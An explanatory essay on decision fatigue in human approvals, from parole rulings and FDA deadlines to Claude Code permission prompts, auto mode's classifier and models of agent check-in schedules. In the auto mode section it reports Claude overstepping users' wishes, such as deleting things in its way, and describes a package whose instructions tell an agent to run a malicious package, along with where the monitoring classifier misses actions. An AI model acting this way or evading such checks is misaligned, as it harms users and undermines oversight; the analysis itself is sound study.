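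### How planning a break can create the pattern

Even a random order would not rule out another explanation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and whose rulings don't depend on the time of day:

1. The simulation generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which would end in a favourable ruling.
2. Favourable cases took longer on average, as they had in the real hearings.
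3. The judge worked for up to an hour at a time. If the next case would have run past the hour, the judge took a break and heard it at the start of the next session.

Suppose five minutes remain. In one version of the simulation, 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%.

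Late in a session, the share of favourable rulings is well below the overall share of 36%. Longer cases, which are more often favourable, move to the start of the next session and raise the share there. In the simulation, favourable rulings fell from about 45% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, even though every prisoner would have received the same ruling at any other time.

The simulated judge has to know roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the real judges did not see the details in advance, but Glöckner suggests that the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer may have given them an idea. Even without this knowledge, the simulation showed a smaller fall of about 15 percentage points, because it left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done. In the simulation, the case that ran over time was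 more likely to be a long, favourable one, so leaving out the last cases removed too many favourable rulings.

Glöckner estimates that planning could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points. Planning can't easily explain why judges were also so generous first thing in the morning, since they were unlikely to have carried a case over from the day before.

### A second set of rulings

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these objections using 804 other rulings from the same setting. Two of the original authors took part, so this was not an independent replication. The share of successful requests fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, roughly half the original decline. With other factors taken into account, each additional case since the last break reduced a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

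Differences in who had a lawyer explain little of the decline. Prisoners in the first three places in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and those with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying these two figures shows that lawyers would account for a gap of only about three points in parole rates between early and late cases. When the researchers analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, the decline appeared in both groups.

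The evidence on planning is less clear. If judges put off long cases until after a break, the cases late in a session should be shorter. Meier and colleagues found no such trend, but their margin of error is wide enough that cases ten places later could have been almost three minutes shorter. Leaving out the last case of every session was a better test, and it barely changed the decline. When the researchers left out the first three cases or the last three, the decline shrank but did not disappear.

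It is still unclear whether fatigue causes the decline. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found that a demanding task had almost no effect on their self-control afterwards. The effect in the original parole study was about 50 times as large by the same measure. A difference of that size makes it unlikely that fatigue explains the whole decline, even though a morning in court may be far more tiring than a short laboratory task.

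Findings from other records of real decisions are mixed. Meier and colleagues cite one study in which voters were more likely to choose the status quo further down a long ballot, and another in which judges were less likely to grant asylum to the *earlier* applicants of the day.

Even if the criticism is right, a decline in successful requests therefore remains, at about half the size reported in the original study. Fatigue is one possible cause. This is a reason to test whether a person's fortieth answer to an approval request differs from their first, but it doesn't show that the fortieth would be worse.

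### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It had no time limit for its reviews until 1992, when a new law introduced deadlines and let it collect fees from drug companies. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for drugs it considered a priority. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

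Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline were less safe than others. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it was later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

The FDA found mistakes in the data from Carpenter's team, and Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported both the original and corrected figures.

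| Drugs approved | Severe problems, original figures | Severe problems, corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 3% | 5% |

Carpenter admitted that the researchers had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. Such mistakes matter because the numbers of drugs are small. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the 226 others. The correction weakened the result, but by a standard test, a gap this wide would still arise by chance about 1% of the time or less.

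A more serious problem is that the two groups may have contained different kinds of drugs. The FDA can approve a simple application early, but one with worrying trial results may take until the deadline to review. Drugs approved near a deadline might then have more safety problems even if reviewers were equally careful with every application.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined this problem with data from a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Some of the reviews took place before 1992, when there was no deadline, so the researchers could check whether approvals bunched at the same point in a review even then. They also used matching, which compares drugs approved near a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Matching can account only for recorded differences, which would not include a reviewer's private doubts about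 a drug.

The study found that approvals clustered just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that these problems may have arisen because reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss a drug's risks and decide what its label should tell doctors. If so, some of these drugs may have deserved approval but with a stronger warning from the start. The developer would make a similar mistake by letting the agent run `setup.py` but forgetting to restrict it to the test server.

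Carpenter and colleagues also explain that an agency might accept this risk because a missed deadline brings a quick penalty, such as a funding cut, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. A developer faces a similar choice, because they can see immediately that an agent is idle but may not notice a deleted file until the following week.

### Month ends, December and holidays

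People also hurry to finish work when there is no official deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surged at the ends of months, in December and before major holidays. Explicit quotas and the end of a financial year did not explain the surges. The researchers call this a "desk-clearing" effect, in which regulators rush to finish what is in front of them before a natural stopping point.

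They measured harm through reports of side effects after approval. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including ones that led to hospital stays or deaths. The number of reports is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a drug is, because it depends partly on how many people take the drug and how closely doctors watch for problems.

Different drugs could also reach regulators at different times of year if, for instance, companies hurried to submit applications to meet annual targets. But reviews take months and vary in length, which makes it harder for a company to arrange an approval just before a holiday. The surges also came before each country's own holidays, which fits regulators' calendars better than differences between the drugs. The link with side effects was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed the most. This supports hasty review as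 an explanation but doesn't prove it, because regulators did not choose at random which drugs to rush.

If developers behave like the regulators, an agent that waits for a breakpoint and holds its questions until the end of the day could avoid interrupting developers' work but get less careful decisions from them.

### Why more approvals need not mean worse judgement

The parole judges refused more requests late in a session, while the drug regulators approved more as a deadline or holiday approached, possibly because people under strain choose whatever finishes the task with the least effort. For the judges, this was a refusal or a postponement. A drug regulator can't postpone without missing the deadline, and a refusal may bring the same application back later. For a developer facing a permission prompt, the easiest choice is usually to click "allow", so fatigue would be more likely to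 produce careless approvals than careless refusals. But an explanation that fits both more refusals and more approvals is hard to test unless researchers decide beforehand which option is easier.

The parole studies report the *share* of requests that judges granted, whereas the surges in drug approvals are increases in the *number* of approvals. That number would also rise if regulators made more decisions of every kind before a deadline.

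Suppose, though, that the share of approvals does rise near a deadline. Regulators review 200 applications far from a deadline and 200 near one, and 20 drugs in each group are unsafe.

| When and how they review | Unsafe drugs approved | Safe drugs approved | Approval rate | Catch rate | Unsafe share of approved drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the deadline | 8 of 20 | 120 of 180 | 64% | 60% | 6% |
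| Near it, with fewer needless refusals | 8 of 20 | 160 of 180 | 84% | 60% | 5% |
| Near it, with less care | 16 of 20 | 152 of 180 | 84% | 20% | 10% |

As with permission prompts, the approval rate doesn't show how carefully people decided. Near the deadline, it is 84% whether the regulators miss 8 unsafe drugs or 16. Later safety records would reveal the difference, since 5% of the approved drugs would turn out to be unsafe in the first case and 10% in the second. The drug studies therefore provide better evidence about the quality of decisions than a rise in approvals could.

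Safety records can also mislead if the drugs near a deadline are riskier to begin with. If 35 of the 200 were unsafe and regulators still caught 60% of them, they would approve 14 unsafe drugs and, at their usual rate of two in three, 110 of the 165 safe ones. About 11% of the approved drugs would then be unsafe, slightly more than in the careless case, even though the regulators had been as careful as ever.

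The drug evidence is also limited because a refused drug never goes on sale and so leaves no safety record. Researchers can count the approved drugs that did harm but not the harmful drugs that regulators stopped, so they can't calculate the catch rate, which is the share of harmful drugs that were refused. It is hard to measure whether a developer's catch rate falls over a coding session for the same reason, since a refused command never runs.

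### What happened to the prisoners

Parole is different because prisoners who are denied early release usually leave prison eventually. Meier and colleagues could check which prisoners had returned to prison by 2013, whether or not a judge had released them early. For each additional place a prisoner was from the last break, their chance of returning was about one percentage point higher.

The researchers estimate that for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue, getting parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points. They conclude that early release itself reduced reoffending. If they are right, many of the extra refusals late in a session were mistakes that left both the prisoner and the public worse off.

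An effect that large is hard to believe when only 42% of prisoners in the study returned. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 115 percentage points, the upper end of which is impossible. Another explanation is that the prisoners who appeared late were more likely to reoffend for reasons missing from the files, in which case the judges would have been right to refuse more of them. Of the 12 characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked, only having a lawyer differed clearly between early and late cases, and it had almost no link with returning to prison. But they had no record of what was said at the hearings, where a judge might have noticed a risk that the files did not show.

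## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic planted dangerous requests in Claude Code to measure how many of them people catch, which ordinary records can't show. It published the results in August 2026, when it announced that its automated check, *auto mode*, would replace most permission prompts. The company also looked at how many prompts each person had already answered, so the study bears directly on whether people's judgment gets worse as they answer more prompts.

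### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, so the code was not their own. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous could happen.

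Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

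People caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. People and auto mode therefore tended to miss the same commands, probably because some were harder to recognise than others. If both had needed to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

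### Why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which is some evidence that the later commands were no harder to recognise as dangerous.

Late in a session, testers refused a plainly dangerous command 5% of the time. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, so the testers were barely distinguishing the dangerous command from an ordinary one. The rate at which testers refused harmless commands would be a better comparison, but Anthropic did not publish it.

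It also did not publish how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, but the averages give a rough upper limit. If the catch rate in the middle of a session was between 5% and 17%, the late group can have had at most about 300 testers, because a larger group would have brought the overall rate below 13.6%. With 100 testers in that group, 5% would mean five refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance unless the late group was very small.

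It is less clear that anyone became more careless. Anthropic says that the dangerous command appeared "partway through each session", but not whether it chose the position at random. Even a random position would leave a problem, because a tester who clicks quickly may get through more prompts than one who reads them.

Suppose there are 1,000 testers, none of whom becomes more or less careful during the session. Six hundred are slow readers, who refuse 21% of dangerous commands and finish before their fiftieth prompt. The other 400 are quick clickers, who refuse 5% and get through 100 prompts. If the dangerous command appears at a random point in each session, half of the quick clickers will see it in their first 50 prompts and the other half later.

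| When the command appeared | Slow readers who refused | Quick clickers who refused | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 50 prompts | 126 of 600 | 10 of 200 | 136 of 800 (17%) |
| After 50 prompts | None got this far | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 (5%) |

These invented testers produce the same fall as the real ones, although each of them is equally careful from start to finish. Session length could also depend on the task. A harder task may need more commands and take up more of the tester's attention, which would lower the catch rate through dual-task interference.

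A fairer test would include only testers who went past 50 prompts, and compare those who saw the dangerous command early with those who saw it late. In the example, both groups would refuse it 5% of the time. If the early group in the real data refused it more often, something about the session made people less careful.

Habituation would be the obvious explanation. The prompts look alike, and nearly all the ones a tester sees are for harmless commands. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they were concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

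That remark also fits growing trust, which is different because it can be a reasonable inference. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next command is dangerous is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones, or 14% after five commands and 2% after 50. Even an alert person who reasoned this way would see less and less point in reading the prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably.

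Fatigue could produce the same decline, as researchers have proposed for the parole judges, and so could impatience to finish a paid session. These explanations need different remedies. A break might help a tired person but would do little for someone with good reason to trust the agent. Changing the look of the prompt might help with habituation. Trust would presumably drop if the person switched to an unfamiliar agent. Anthropic's study did not vary breaks, the look of the prompt or which agent people used.

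The fall in the refusal rate, whatever its cause, accounts for only a small part of the failures. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved a dangerous command.

### Why most testers approved it even at the start

The testers had little to lose, because approving a command that deleted everything would only have deleted files in somebody else's test environment. Some may have noticed the danger and decided it didn't matter, which the study would have counted as a miss. Of the developers who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The catch rate could therefore be higher when people are working on their own systems. On the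 other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, which would have raised the catch rate in the study.

Dangerous commands were also rare, at one per session, and the testers weren't warned to expect any. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives some idea of how people do when they are looking for threats. It reports more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warned them about threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. The average player caught two thirds of these, and players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones.

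This was a hobby project rather than a controlled study, and the people who chose to play may know more about security than most. But the gap between 14% and two thirds is large enough to suggest that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for one.

Players' vigilance also led them to refuse many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which developers commonly use to clear old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. A developer who blocked safe commands as often as many players did would find the agent very slow to work with and might soon stop using prompts at all.

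The players did worst with commands like `python3 setup.py`, where the danger is inside a script. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although a log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players missed the game's three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, so they would probably have caught a harmful `setup.py` even less often.

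Players of the game improved over the first few commands and then made more mistakes towards the end, in short runs as well as long ones. This looks more like hurry than habituation, which would depend on the number of prompts. The game's creator suggests that players may have been rushing to fit in extra commands before time ran out.

### Rejecting 3% of commands and 39% of plans

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes changes but can't edit anything until the user approves. In the August announcement, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

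The timing of plans may help people judge them carefully. A plan arrives before the work starts, often while the user is waiting for it. Jenkins and colleagues found that people were most likely to answer a browser message during a wait. Plans are also much rarer than permission prompts, so people have less chance to get used to them. Someone who asks the agent to fix the reporting tool might see one plan and then 40 commands.

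But rejecting a plan is somewhat different from refusing a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can approve a plan in several ways or choose to keep planning. A user who likes most of the plan but wants to add a step would presumably keep planning, and the usage data may count this as a rejection. This is closer to asking for a revision than to stopping a dangerous action, and little work is lost because the agent hasn't built anything yet.

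Plans probably also need changing more often than individual commands. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A user can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan even though the individual commands may all look sensible.

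If plans have faults more often than commands do, that could explain the whole gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates, even if people review both with equal care. Suppose people notice half of all faults and never reject anything sound. They would reject 39% of plans if 78% had a fault, and 3% of commands if 6% had one. These shares are invented. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones, and the company did not report any test with faults planted in plans.

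Self-selection is also a problem, because developers choose whether to have the agent plan first. Those who do presumably want to check its approach, and they might also read permission prompts more carefully than average. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show people the same plan at different moments.

Even a user who often sends plans back may still be following the agent's lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the agent favoured an option the researchers had randomly assigned. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A developer could similarly ask for three changes to a plan and never question the agent's choice of server.

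### Approvals that remove later prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic wrote that people pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them. The rise fits that claim, but it could have other causes. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to auto mode, which was already available.

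Many users had also set up Claude Code to show them fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python script, so the agent could run `python3 setup.py` without prompting the developer. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

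If a developer in the middle of fixing the invoice bug clicks "allow", they approve one command. If they click "don't ask again" to get rid of the interruption, they may also give up the chance to judge later commands. Claude Code has since added a button to some shell prompts that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. So a choice made at a busy moment can still have effects hours later, when the developer is no longer busy.

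Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Someone who has allowed the same kind of command 20 times may want the agent to stop asking, or may have been rushing to meet a deadline. In the second case, a system that learned from those approvals would create a permanent rule from decisions the person made without paying attention.

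### What developers believe about their own care

The testers' results are hard to reconcile with what developers say about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. If half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, roughly half should have refused a plainly dangerous command.

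The two groups did different things in different settings, so the comparison is rough. People may also mean only that they read carefully when it matters. In the same survey, 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if they look at each prompt long enough to notice when one is unusual, which a developer who clicks "allow" out of habit won't do.

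The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were more willing to admit to inattention. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. People do seem to take somewhat more care with riskier actions.

Careful code reviewers as a group did not check requests significantly more closely. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands and changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check. The link with inspecting changes is only a correlation, but it fits the complaint that most permission prompts show a command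 without its effects.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something other than awareness probably explains it, such as the kind of work people do or a preference for watching the agent and interrupting it when something looks wrong.

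Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a random sample of developers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 responses, and those they discarded included 251 that had been completed suspiciously fast. They did not measure whether people review less carefully as a session goes on, and list this as a hypothesis for future research. In the other survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful, but they may have meant over months of use rather than within a session.

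### How auto mode decides what to block

Auto mode hands most of these judgements to a *classifier*, a language model that sorts the agent's actions into those it should allow and those it should block. Anthropic described the process in March:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
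2. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. It sees what the user has asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful.
3. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful. A slower second check then reconsiders those cases and lets the harmless ones through.
4. If the second check also blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to the user.

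The tester study doesn't report how often people or auto mode wrongly blocked harmless commands. The March post does report a rate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff.

Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would stop about nine dangerous actions and four harmless ones. A person who refused 3% of all commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones would stop about one dangerous action and 29 harmless ones. The figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. Some refusals of harmless actions might also be useful, for example if the person wanted the agent to try another approach.

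The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. These cases are harder to classify than plainly dangerous commands, and with only 52 of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

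Scripts are hard for the classifier to judge, as they are for people. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the classifier is meant to judge the contents. But in the March design it did not see the contents of files the agent had only read, which would include the developer's old `setup.py`. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) raised a similar concern on his weblog after the August announcement. He agreed that asking people to approve everything doesn't work, but described an outside package whose instructions tell the agent to download and run a second, malicious package before testing. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about such attacks.

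Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison involved real consequences. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

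The company had an interest in the outcome of all these tests. It sells Claude Code, and it says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It published the tester study as part of a product announcement, without the detail outsiders would need to check the result on timing. Its advice is more cautious than the headline comparison, since both the March and August posts recommend that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The study shows that auto mode does better than clicking through prompts as most testers did, but not how it compares with a person who reads them.

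### The prompts that remain

The August change covered only some Claude Code plans. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this, according to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can still switch back to approving actions by hand.

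A developer who once saw 50 prompts in an afternoon may see one or none in auto mode, so habituation should matter less. But the remaining prompt may come after the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row, perhaps an hour after the developer last thought about the reporting tool. The developer will then have more to recall than someone who has been approving each step, and the request is more likely to be one they should refuse. The testers saw the dangerous command among routine prompts, so their catch rate of 13.6% is a poor guide to how people will handle a rare prompt.

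## Two models of when an agent should stop and ask

Even if an automated check handles most of an agent's actions, someone has to decide when the agent should make the few remaining requests for approval. One recent paper calculates which checkpoints would take the least of the user's time, and another calculates what number of requests would let the least danger through.

### What a late check costs

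Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the five tasks, people saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. When something had gone wrong, they usually went through the same cycle:

1. The user *confirms*, comparing the agent's result with what they expected.
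2. If it looks wrong, the user *diagnoses* the problem by reading through the agent's steps in order until they find the first mistake.
3. The user *corrects* the agent by explaining what it should have done.
4. The agent *redoes* everything from the faulty step onwards while the user waits.

Suppose the developer's agent sets up the reporting tool in 12 steps and enters the wrong database name at step 2. If the developer checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. If they check after step 3, it has to redo two. But checking after every step would interrupt them 12 times, usually when nothing was wrong.

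### The formula for expected time

The model looks for the schedule with the lowest expected time for the user. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to a correct result is

T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × [diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + correct + redo steps *m* to *j* + V(*m* − 1)].

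The sum covers each step *m* at which the first error could have happened. V(*j*) is the expected time still needed once the user has verified step *j*, if the agent chooses later checks optimally. It is zero after the final step. If the first error was at step *m*, the last step known to be right is *m* − 1, so the user continues from there. The redone steps can go wrong again.

If every step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error between the two checks is *p* raised to the number of steps. The chance that the first error comes at the second step is *p* × (1 − *p*).

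The formula is recursive because the best place for one check depends on where the later checks will go. This is the main difference from Horvitz's rule, which applies to one interruption at a time. Zhou and colleagues solve the formula with *dynamic programming*, which solves the smallest part of a problem first and reuses each answer in the next larger part. Here, the smallest part is the last step of the task, so the program calculates the cost of finishing from there, then from the step before, and so on back to the start.

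### One check or two

In a simple example, a task has two steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out the time for corrections because the user has to correct every error, no matter when they find it.

The calculation starts with the last step. If the user has already verified step 1, only step 2 remains. Let *x* be the expected time from there. One time in ten, the user has to diagnose one step, wait for the agent to redo it and check again:

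*x* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33.

Now let *y* be the expected time if the user checks after each step. If step 1 is right, they move on to the case above. If it is wrong, they fix it and start again:

*y* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *y*), so *y* = 2.4 ÷ 0.9 = 2.67.

Finally, let *z* be the expected time with one check at the end. There is a 10% chance that step 1 was wrong, in which case the user diagnoses one step and the agent redoes both. There is a 9% chance that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. The user then diagnoses two steps, the agent redoes one, and only step 2 still needs checking:

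*z* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *z*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *z* = 1.69 ÷ 0.9 = 1.88.

A single check at the end is therefore faster. If each step succeeds only half the time, the same equations become

- *x* = 1 + 0.5 × (2 + *x*), so *x* = 4
- *y* = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + *y*), so *y* = 8
- *z* = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + *z*) + 0.25 × (3 + 4), so *z* = 8.5.

| Chance that a step succeeds | One check at the end | A check after each step |
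|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

The two plans tie at a success rate of about 62%. These figures assume the agent sticks to its plan after an error. If it could switch to checking each step after step 1 failed, the 8.5 would drop to 8.25, still more than 8.

The result also depends on how long a check takes. If the developer has to leave the invoice bug each time, a check might take three units instead of one. At a success rate of 50%, one check at the end would then take 14.5 units and two checks would take 16, so the single check would be faster even with a very unreliable agent.

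Zhou and colleagues ran larger versions of the calculation on a 16-step image-editing task. When the success rate per step was 70% or less, the program placed a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final one was left. When four steps in the middle were less reliable, the checks clustered around them.

They also simulated 5,000 runs of schedules that placed checks at random. The best of these took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule, which used the same number of checks. So when a task's steps are about equally reliable, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right *number* of checks.

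### The test with 48 people

In the main experiment, 48 people from a university supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks chosen using the model. Both runs contained an error at the same point.

The extra checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The saving was 17% in shopping, 16% in the game and 7% in image editing. People spent more time confirming, but 17% less time diagnosing and 22% less redoing. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their flow.

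The benefit came almost entirely from early errors:

| Where the error was | Change in completion time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early in the task | About 29% shorter |
| In the middle | About 2% shorter |
| Late in the task | 4.5% longer |

The average saving probably overstates what people would gain in ordinary use, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers used in the model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only add time to those runs. Those rates, 87.5% to 93% per step, reflect agents that finished only about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks. Agents have since become more reliable, and under the model they would need fewer checks.

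The checks also didn't interrupt any other task, because participants watched a loading screen while the agent worked. Jenkins and colleagues found that people were most likely to respond to a browser message during this kind of wait. Someone in the middle of fixing a bug might find the same checks much more disruptive.

### Why early checks may be worth more

Checking early is also better in a different model. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that knows only roughly what the user wants, such as one writing a literature review. Each check by the user brings the agent closer to what the user intends, and it drifts away again as it works alone. Luo and Ding prove that, for a fixed number of checks, the gaps between them should never get shorter as the work goes on.

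The proof's two main assumptions are that the drift after a review depends only on how many steps have passed since then, and that a later review takes more work because there is more to read. If a gap of six steps comes before a gap of three, swapping them leaves the total drift unchanged but moves the review between them three steps earlier, when it takes less work. The same kind of swap improves any schedule in which a gap is shorter than the one before it.

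Luo and Ding assume that a fixed fraction of the error remains after a review, whereas the formula for expected time assumes that a review removes the whole error. But the fraction is the same for every review, so in this model a tired or distracted person does as well as a fresh one.

### A user who never misses a mistake

Zhou and colleagues' model is meant for situations where a result is clearly either right or wrong, an uncorrected error spoils later steps, and the user doesn't know the task well enough to go straight to the likely fault. Once the user approves a step, the model treats all the earlier ones as correct.

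The model also assumes that a person who checks will always recognise an error. This is its most important assumption for approval requests, and the researchers' own observations count against it. In five of the 40 runs they watched at the start, people failed to identify an error. In two, they couldn't tell whether a hotel was a bad choice or just a debatable one. In the other three, they saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but didn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. These people were looking for errors and had no other work to distract them. The main experiment measured how long people took, so it doesn't show how often they missed an error.

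*Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017), a paper on supercomputers, gives an idea of how much is lost when a check misses some errors. It considers a long calculation that a faulty chip can corrupt without warning. A quick test partway through catches only a share *r* of the errors. A slower test at the end catches all of them, and if it finds one, the computer repeats the calculation from its last saved state.

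With one quick test at the halfway point, their formula gives the work lost to an error, as a share of the whole calculation:

share lost = 1 − *r* ÷ 4.

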